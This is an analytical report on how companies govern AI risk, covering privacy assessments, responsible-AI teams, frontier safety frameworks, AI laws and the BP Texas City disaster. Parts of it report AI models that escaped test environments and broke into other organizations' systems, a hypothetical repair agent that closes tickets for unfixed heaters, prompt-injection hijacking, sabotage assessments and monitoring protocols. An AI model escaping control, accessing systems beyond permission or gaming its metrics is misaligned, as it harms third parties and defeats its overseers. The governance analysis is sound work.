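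Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security staff in 12 markets (Cisco 2026). The study was double-blind and didn't recruit respondents through a professional association. Security MEA's *AI Is Reshaping Data Privacy and Governance Priorities* reports that 90 percent of companies had expanded their privacy programs, mainly because of AI. But all of the respondents had data privacy responsibilities, so the study can't show how often AI work goes to departments that don't handle privacy.

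Privacy teams may have shrunk at about the time that Cisco's respondents said their programs were growing. In a separate survey of over 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA's *State of Privacy 2026* found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. Some of the drop may reflect a change in who answered.

### AI questions on a privacy form

Privacy departments often handle AI by adapting their existing privacy impact assessments, in which staff record what personal data a product will use, why it needs the data, who will receive it and how people could be harmed. IAPP describes organizations adding questions about AI to these assessments and recommends the practice to avoid creating unnecessary paperwork.

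IBM's leaders gave responsibility for AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Staff had built a system to track privacy assessments and compliance with European data protection law, and they extended it to cover AI. IBM says that reusing the system made the change smooth and let the company keep developing AI quickly. Mastercard's program grew out of privacy and data strategy. Its AI reviewers concentrate on projects that use personal information or may affect people, society or the company's reputation. A council led jointly by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer examines anything that might be high risk.

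Questions about AI in a privacy assessment only help if someone does the assessment. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of respondents said their organizations carried out privacy assessments regularly, using established triggers built into business processes. Another 19 percent said theirs did them regularly but without fully established triggers, and 24 percent said case by case, which IAPP says leaves some privacy risk unmanaged. The usual trigger is a new use of personal data. A model that controls a factory's boilers may use no personal data, so its designers could skip the assessment, including any questions about AI.

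The property company's repair agent would certainly trigger an assessment, because it reads tenants' messages. The assessment form would reveal some of the agent's risks much more reliably than others.

| What could go wrong | Would the form bring it up? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads messages it doesn't need | Yes, because staff must say what data it uses and why |
| The vendor keeps tenants' messages or trains a model on them | Yes, if someone has added a question about training |
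| Tenants who write poor English wait longer for repairs | Only if the form asks about unequal treatment and someone tests for it |
| A planted message takes control of the agent | Partly, but security staff would have to test it |
| The agent closes tickets for heaters that still don't work | Probably not, since it may use the data properly while doing so |
| Many landlords' agents develop the same fault | No, because the form covers one company's system |

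AI can make a familiar privacy request difficult to fulfill. Troester-Falk, who founded a privacy firm, gives the example of a person who asks a company to delete her data. Privacy staff know how to find her records, but if a vendor has trained a model on them, removing their influence may require retraining the model or using specialized techniques. A contract can include a standard promise of deletion that the vendor has no practical way to keep. A reviewer has to know enough about training to ask what "deletion" would mean for the system.

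A privacy form is less likely to catch the broken heater. Data protection laws often require personal data to be accurate, so a very careful reviewer could ask whether tickets marked "resolved" would always be accurate. But staff usually complete the assessment before launch, and the agent found its shortcut afterwards. A form that included monthly checks on repairs would work better, but the privacy office would then be supervising maintenance without the staff or expertise to do it.

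Privacy assessments have an advantage over many other corporate risk procedures because they usually consider harm to individuals. Nine in ten respondents to the 2024 survey said their organizations did so when assessing privacy risk. This counts against the prediction that a department will restate a new risk as harm to the company, although IAPP notes that organizations surely define individual harm in different ways. What a company overlooks therefore depends on which department it puts in charge of the risk. A privacy office is likely to consider the tenant, but mainly as someone whose data the company handles, while a legal department may see her mainly as someone who could sue.

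Troester-Falk also describes privacy teams absorbing work because no one else has claimed it. She thinks data scientists should run bias tests, security staff should test for hijacking, and engineers should build the controls on agents, while privacy teams help define what must happen. At many companies those other teams are small or don't exist yet, so the work stays with privacy. This looks more like a task that other departments were glad to avoid than like Abbott's competition between professions. Her article is a practitioner's opinion piece and gives no count of how often this happens.

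Boston Consulting Group built its own tool after it found no product on the market that met its needs. Specialists use it to record business, technical, security, data protection, legal and "responsible AI" risks for each project. Staff can use the last category for risks that don't fit the others. The firm also treats some uses as high risk that the law does not, such as those that may involve children. In IAPP's report, the firm describes its process but doesn't say how many projects it has changed or stopped.

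### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Before privacy offices took on much of this work, some technology companies had employees or small teams working on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". Three studies, all from before the recent growth of AI agents, describe what happened to these employees and teams.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd drew on interviews with "ethics owners", the people responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. The companies wanted to answer public criticism, but their staff also believed strongly in merit, technical solutions and the market. Metcalf and colleagues argued that these beliefs pushed ethics work towards forms already comfortable to the industry. For example, an engineer can easily accept a new checklist or testing tool without asking whether the company should build the product.

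Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most described reactive work, done in response to bad publicity or outside pressure. It was often unclear who was responsible, and employees' performance measures gave little credit for preventing harm. Some organizations were beginning to review systems earlier and to make the work part of people's jobs, so the researchers saw a field in transition. However, their interviewees already cared about the subject and might have been unusually aware of what was missing.

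Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) and found three main obstacles to AI ethics work. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships staff depended on. Employees who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. The companies had published principles, but their policies, daily practice and results had little connection with each other. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, experienced such a reorganization in November 2022, when Twitter cut the machine learning ethics team she led.

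### What has changed since

Companies now start work on AI governance earlier than Rakova's interviewees described. In IAPP's 2024 survey, 47 percent of respondents said AI governance was one of their organization's top five strategic priorities, and 10 percent complained of a lack of board support. Thirty percent of organizations that were not using AI were already working on its governance. Unlike voluntary principles, new laws, particularly the EU's AI Act, set deadlines for this work.

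AI governance may also have become a better career than ethics work that managers hardly notice. Kanthasamy and Jones found that median pay was $169,700 for people who worked on both privacy and AI governance, and $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy. People who get AI duties may already be more senior, so the gap doesn't show how much the duties themselves add to pay.

Measurement has improved much less. When IAPP asked what made it hard to report on AI governance, the most common answer, given by 61 percent, was the lack of tangible metrics. That is close to what Ali's interviewees said, and it supports the prediction that a department will struggle with the parts of a risk it has no measure for. Randstad's experience after its technology chief left suggests that AI programs still depend on who is in charge.

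Staff also may not have gained much control over AI systems already in use. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 percent thought it could do so within an hour. Only 36 percent said that humans approved most of the actions AI systems proposed before they were carried out. Some respondents may work far from the people who run these systems, but a company that has given someone authority to stop an AI system would normally want its auditors and security staff to know how.

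The newer evidence includes little about the personal risk that Ali and colleagues described. Companies provided the case studies in IAPP's report, and a company is unlikely to volunteer a story about an employee who objected to a launch and was ignored. Neither IAPP's report nor ISACA's preview reports how many launches were delayed by objections. Confidential interviews with privacy office staff who do this work would best show whether a larger department protects them better than a small ethics team did.

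### Privacy law as an earlier test

Companies had privacy officers long before they had AI governance, so we can use privacy to test the prediction that procedure grows faster than evidence of reduced harm. The two best-known sets of interviews led to very different conclusions.

The earliest study covered here, Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), drew on interviews with nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers saw their job as more than following rules about notice and consent, and they tried to work out what customers expected and bring that into business decisions early. Bamberger and Mulligan partly credited the Federal Trade Commission, which enforced a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and laws that required companies to disclose data breaches. Because companies could be penalized under a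 vague standard, executives needed someone who could judge what might go wrong.

Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), compared companies in five countries and found the strongest privacy officers in the United States and Germany. In both countries, the officers had influence with senior management and helped spread responsibility for privacy through the business units. German law also protects a data protection officer's independence.

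Waldman, the law professor who applied Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance to technology companies, interviewed less senior employees. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that engineers often understood privacy narrowly, as security or giving users notice, and had little contact with privacy staff while designing products. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), he interviewed scores of technology employees and found that assessments, policies and training created a record of compliance while products kept collecting large amounts of data. Many of them sincerely believed they were protecting privacy, which is consistent with Edelman's theory.

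The choice of interviewees explains some of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading privacy officers, so their results show what a privacy office can achieve rather than what the average one does. Such an officer can also accurately describe an ambitious program without knowing that an engineer well below her treats it as paperwork. Waldman's interviewees are closer to the product, but a junior engineer may not know that senior staff changed or rejected a design before it reached him.

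Researchers also disagree about the effect of vague laws. Edelman and Waldman expect companies to fill the gaps with procedures that suit them. Bamberger and Mulligan found that uncertainty could make companies more careful, as long as a regulator might punish a bad result. Both could be right about different regulators. A vague AI law would be more likely to help, and less likely to just produce paperwork, if officials examined what happened to the people affected instead of only asking to see the assessment.

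IAPP's 2024 survey of its members provides some support for Waldman. Of the respondents, 91 percent were at least somewhat confident that their organizations complied with privacy laws, but 44 percent said their organizations did not effectively implement privacy by design, which means building privacy into a product from the start. If everyone answered both questions, at least 35 percent must have said both (91 + 44 − 100). Those respondents thought their company could more or less satisfy the law without doing much to shape its products. Neither the survey nor Waldman's interviews measured whether people suffered less harm, so they are evidence only about the parts of the prediction that concern procedure and design.

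### Where the two kinds of evidence clash

Surveys and interviews both find too few resources and too few measures. They differ most on how isolated and how well supported the people responsible for a risk are. Only 15 percent of respondents to IAPP's questions on AI said the AI governance team was cut off from other teams, and few said it lacked board support. The engineers Waldman interviewed and the ethics staff Ali interviewed described much weaker connections between the people responsible for a risk and the people building the product.

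Some of the difference may be progress, since most of the interviews are older than the survey. Another likely reason is that a privacy manager who sits on a committee with engineering, security and legal staff will think her team is well connected, while engineers who never attend may disagree. IAPP also found that organizations with AI governance committees reported fewer problems with unclear mandates, but well-run companies may be more likely to set up a committee.

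Researchers could settle more of this by asking each company's privacy manager what her assessment of a product found, and asking the product's engineer what he changed because of it. At the property company, she might truthfully answer that she had reviewed every use of tenants' data. He might answer that he had shortened how long the vendor kept tenants' messages but left the agent's target unchanged.

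## How frontier AI developers govern catastrophic risk

Most of the companies in these surveys made existing departments responsible for AI, but frontier developers began by creating new frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to appoint an officer to oversee it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The earliest frameworks predate any law requiring them, so these companies are a good place to look for evidence that a new risk can stay outside existing compliance categories.

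### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework connects what a model can do to what its developer must do about it. The usual steps are:

1. Staff describe a way that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. They set a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that catastrophe much more likely.
3. They test new models to see how close they are to the threshold.
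4. If a model has reached it, or they can't rule that out, the company strengthens its safeguards.
5. Senior executives decide whether to continue training or release the model, and the board oversees them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

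OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and to have them in place during development too if the model is Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. It tightened security while it ran more tests. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be placed at that level.

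OpenAI designed part of its response after it suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold. A commentary on the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

The tests are also more useful for showing that a model's risk is low than for showing that it is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, explains that a model can reach the target score on a test without having reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) had this problem when testing for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

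Even a perfect test would measure a model's abilities but not the danger it poses. For example, a developer can find out whether a model gives useful advice about a virus without knowing how many people would use that advice to kill.

### Three developers on the five marks

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite it.

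| Mark | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own definition | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severe harm from models that reach "critical capability levels" |
| Its own measure | Capability thresholds, and a risk report every three to six months | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels, with tests that give early warning |
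| A named owner | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders | Internal councils rather than one officer |
| An independent reporting line | Partly: the board and a trust receive the reports | Partly: a board committee oversees decisions | Weak: the councils belong to the company |
| Authority to delay or stop work | The chief executive and the officer, deciding together | Executives, who can reject the group's advice | A governance body must approve the safety case before general release |

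All three developers have a definition of catastrophic risk and a way to measure it, which took decades to develop for cyber risk. They are weakest on independent oversight. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the responsible scaling officer. Someone in that position understands the models well and has the seniority to be heard, which Equifax's security chief lacked, but he also helps lead the research that creates the risk.

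Anthropic partly makes up for this in other ways. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, so executives would find it hard to hide a bad result from everyone who could recognize one.

Both companies have also begun to bring in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with evaluators who have access similar to employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Like internal auditors, these evaluators can warn the company, but the frameworks don't give them the power to stop a training run.

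### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more capable models. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release.

Williams and Freund point out that this commitment always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

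On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists a few times in the first year when it fell short of its own rules. For example, it completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full capabilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushing had made the tests worse. This reason is sensible, but outsiders could not check whether convenience also influenced the decision.

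Other effects of the policy are easier to believe. Anthropic says that having to comply pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It switched on the third level of safeguards in May 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Its main reason was that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest security standard, which would protect a model from the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would act by then, but they had moved slowly.

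Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also added three ways for outsiders to judge the company:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress, and the goals are not binding.
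- Risk reports explain how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.
- Outside experts must review a risk report in some circumstances. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments.

The requirement for outside review applies only if two conditions are met. First, a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. In February 2026 none of its models met this test, though the company was running trial reviews.

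Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving such highly capable models. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation the rewrite was meant for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's observation that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If that continues, Anthropic may seldom have a lead large enough to trigger the first promise.

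Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than reporting a high risk and explaining why the company is going ahead. They also think a company that blames a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation.

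They ended up more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Keeping the promise and using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. Their argument is convincing about honesty but less so about safety, since a promise that a company might break can still make it hesitate. Anthropic used to need a reason to relax its strict requirements, whereas now it needs a reason to go beyond its existing safeguards.

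### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually be able to elect a majority of the board. The policy gives them further powers, some of which Anthropic added in April 2026.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the Trust can do |
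|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary risk report and the plans based on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Read the decision afterwards |
| Going ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks | The board and the Trust | Block approval of the report |
| Getting an outside review of a risk report | The Trust can request one | Require Anthropic to arrange it |
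| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic | Approve or reject its choice |
| Changing the policy | The board | Give its opinion |
| Changing the Trust's own powers | A large supermajority of stockholders | Object, but not prevent it |

The last row is based on 2023, when Anthropic described the Trust as one that stockholders can change without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree. The Trust is therefore not fully independent of the investors, though it is independent of the executives.

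The greatest power of Anthropic's trustees is over who sits on the board, which works slowly. If they disagreed with a decision to release a model, they could replace directors over time, but the model might already be in use. They can block a risk report faster, though only when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its competitors. Whether a comparison played a "major role" is a matter of interpretation, and the policy gives such judgment calls to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

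### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has had several teams for the risks of advanced AI and has moved or dissolved most of them.

| Team | Its task | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems more capable than people | OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders left | To spread the work across its research teams |
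| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 and moved its staff to other teams | Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work more independently |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026 | Routine reorganization |
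| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from its models | OpenAI announced it in October 2023. The *Financial Times* reported that it closed the team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Streamlining before a share offering, according to the newspaper |

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left, he complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Departing employees may have other grievances, but a company can't make up for the shortage he described by redistributing staff.

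The dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about whether the word "disbanded" applies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson who says that OpenAI has "not disbanded" it. The spokesperson describes separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had reported much the same arrangement, with senior people in existing teams taking over particular subjects.

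Dividing the work by subject may improve the work on each one. A biologist who works with other biologists will probably notice a dangerous result sooner than a generalist would, and bank supervisors gave a similar reason for leaving climate risk with loan officers. But a danger that spans subjects may not clearly be anyone's responsibility. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain could fill that gap herself, but she would have to look for problems that none of the three leaders is responsible for finding.

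### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

California was the first American state to make these frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and set up a group of experts to advise on a replacement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The new law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. They can face penalties if they don't follow it. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers.

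New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies that follow it an accepted way to show that they meet the Act's mandatory duties. The code requires a safety and security framework that makes clear who is responsible for each risk.

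These laws mostly leave developers to write their own rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law also does little to stop a company from openly abandoning a commitment, because a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. This requirement does make it harder to abandon a commitment secretly.

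Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to legal requirements by keeping two documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI has the Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

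OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the company's legal framework, which is separate from its voluntary one, and decides which updates are needed. The safety committee and the head of preparedness can also propose changes, and important changes go to a board committee, so compliance staff don't have sole control. The legal department's role would be more worrying if OpenAI neglected its voluntary framework because the legal one satisfied regulators.

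In one respect, the legal documents have kept the category of catastrophic risk from narrowing. Williams and Freund note that in February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy without explaining why. Its compliance framework, as the company described it before SB 53 took effect, covers all of them. Anthropic may have had good reasons to concentrate on the worst dangers, but without SB 53 it would have had less need to keep assessing the others.

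Companies could still use standard documents in place of judgment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, includes sections on responsibilities, resources and a healthy risk culture. A small safety team could save months by starting from it. A company that only wanted to look compliant could also copy it, and a regulator reading the result might not see the difference. Incident reports are harder to copy because they have to describe something that happened.

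### Classifying the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Staff, regulators and journalists could put such an incident into at least three categories, each leading to a different investigation.

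| Label | Main question | Likely remedy | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | How did the model get out and get in? | Stronger isolation and fewer permissions | Why the model went beyond its task |
| Alignment failure | Why did the model do something its developer didn't want? | Changes to training, and better tests of behavior | Weak barriers that another model could exploit |
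| Exempt research | Does the law apply to this test? | A legal opinion | The harm to the other organization |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to security, alignment and monitoring. The company isolated risky work from the internet, began applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, and set up automated monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

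That procedure avoids an argument about whose problem it is while the model is still running. It also gives working staff a rule for when to stop, which few of the privacy and security departments in earlier surveys seem to have had. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's "main security document", although the framework also covers biology and AI self-improvement. An outside reader could easily conclude from that description that the problem was entirely about security.

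Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved in the breach. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, this error also left it without the monitoring that could have revealed the error.

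The incident also fits awkwardly into OpenAI's legal framework. The company's best-developed measures are for cyber risk, and they mainly concern how much a model could help an attacker. The loss of control category covers a model that evades its developer's controls, which is closer to what happened, but OpenAI calls most of its measures for this risk "exploratory". The company also has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and staff may need both.

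Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody may therefore not be reportable, even though a field that has had no disasters needs to study such near misses.

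The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Research is exempt because a laboratory test normally affects only the laboratory. That reason no longer applies once a model enters another company's systems, though the developer could argue that the test is still exempt because it was planned as a laboratory test.

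### The four predictions

The theories predicted that a new risk would go to a department whose tools fit part of it, but this was not true of the frontier developers at first. Anthropic created a new officer position, and OpenAI created a new team for catastrophic risk in 2023, instead of giving the work to their lawyers or security staff. OpenAI's 2026 arrangement fits the prediction better because it divides the risk by existing specialties. This change took less than three years and came after OpenAI had written definitions and thresholds, so companies can apparently start to divide up a separate risk category even when it has a good framework.

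Both companies define catastrophic risk by its effects on the world, which counts against the prediction that staff would restate the risk as harm to the company. Anthropic says its policy aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". In its prospectus, however, Anthropic described many of these dangers as harm to itself, which suggests that a document's purpose strongly affects how its writers describe a risk.

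One partial exception is Anthropic's argument that if it fell behind, less careful developers would lead the field, so damage to its competitive position would endanger the public. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. The argument may be right, but it is hard to test and supports what a company with investors would want to do anyway. Requiring the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rely on it is a reasonable precaution.

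Other evidence also supports the prediction that a department will manage what it can measure and leave no one responsible for the rest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers the company can name in advance and measure. OpenAI says its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory, and that it can't fully study nuclear weapons risks outside classified settings. OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that reached Hugging Face.

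Anthropic's work on sabotage counts against the theories' prediction that a department would fail to respond to a poor measure by examining the danger more closely. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine the company's work. It had concluded that the model was below the threshold that would have required a similar analysis, but said such conclusions were becoming more subjective than it liked. It later made sabotage a separate category.

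The last prediction was that once a law named the risk, documented procedure would grow faster than evidence of reduced harm. Procedure has grown. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a concern passes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and internal review before it appears in a public document. Anthropic will also pay for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

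Symbolic compliance is supposed to demand little of a company, however, and in 2026 two developers went beyond it by pausing or delaying training. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

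The delay is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are cautious than that its framework works. The company's policy leaves it free to pause when it thinks a pause is appropriate, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the legislation he wants. Another chief executive, or Amodei under more pressure, could decide differently without breaking any rule.

The cost of a delay also does not show how much safer it made anyone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement with China. Anthropic could show what its own, much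 shorter delay achieved by listing in its next risk report the security and alignment standards it did not meet in November and identifying which of them it met before training began.

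## Structures that have kept a new risk separate

Frontier developers have had separate structures for catastrophic risk only since 2023, so it is too early to tell how well those structures will last. Oil refiners, banks, drug makers and companies that hold personal data have kept particular risks apart from older categories for much longer.

| Risk | Old category | What split it off | What companies now have |
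|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, leaks and explosions at refineries | Injuries to individual workers | The Texas City explosion of 2005 | Separate indicators for process safety |
| Faulty or misused bank models | A technical check within credit, market and other risks | US guidance of 2011 | A list of all models, and independent staff to test them |
| Misuse of personal data | Legal and IT work | German law in the 1970s, then the EU's GDPR in 2018 | Data protection officers |
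| Side effects of drugs already on sale | Testing before sale | The thalidomide disaster, then EU law | A qualified person for drug safety |

### Injury rates and explosions at BP

On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack open to the air, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers. BP had put the trailers close to the unit for convenience, one of them only 121 feet away.

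BP relied on personal injury rates to judge safety at its refineries. These rates covered falls, vehicle accidents and similar events, which usually hurt one worker at a time. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was also controlling process safety. Process safety means preventing the leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can cause a major accident.

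Injury rates are a very poor measure of the risk of rare explosions. Suppose a refinery has a 2 percent chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. It has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.98^10). If the refinery halves the number of worker falls during that decade, its safety record will look excellent, even though an explosion is as likely as before.

BP's structure made the problem harder to see. Managers combined the figures from each refinery, so the formal reports for the refining and marketing division did not show how any single refinery was doing. BP had no senior leader dedicated to process safety in refining. Its auditors concentrated on whether legally required systems were in place, and apparently did not check whether those systems made the refineries safer.

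By 2005, engineers had studied process safety for decades, and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had issued a standard for it in 1992. BP collected some of the relevant figures, but the Baker Panel concluded that the company had apparently not understood or accepted what they showed. Similarly, EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports the Chemical Safety Board's finding that OSHA had focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. A risk can therefore have its own legal definition for years while both the company and its regulator judge it by a measure meant for a different risk.

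After the explosion, BP appointed several directors to oversee process safety and began tracking fires, leaks and overdue inspections. The industry took longer to agree on common measures. A professional group published a book of suggested indicators in 2007, and the American Petroleum Institute issued a four-tier standard in April 2010. Companies can publish the top two tiers, which count leaks and other releases, and use the lower two inside each plant to track warning signs, such as how often a safety system has activated.

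The CSB counts 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City as successfully closed, which shows that organizations acted on them but doesn't measure how many explosions were avoided. The most convincing improvement is an industry standard that now bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. An inspector can check this by walking around the site, and the ban protects people who would otherwise have been in the trailers, even if the company's safety culture is poor.

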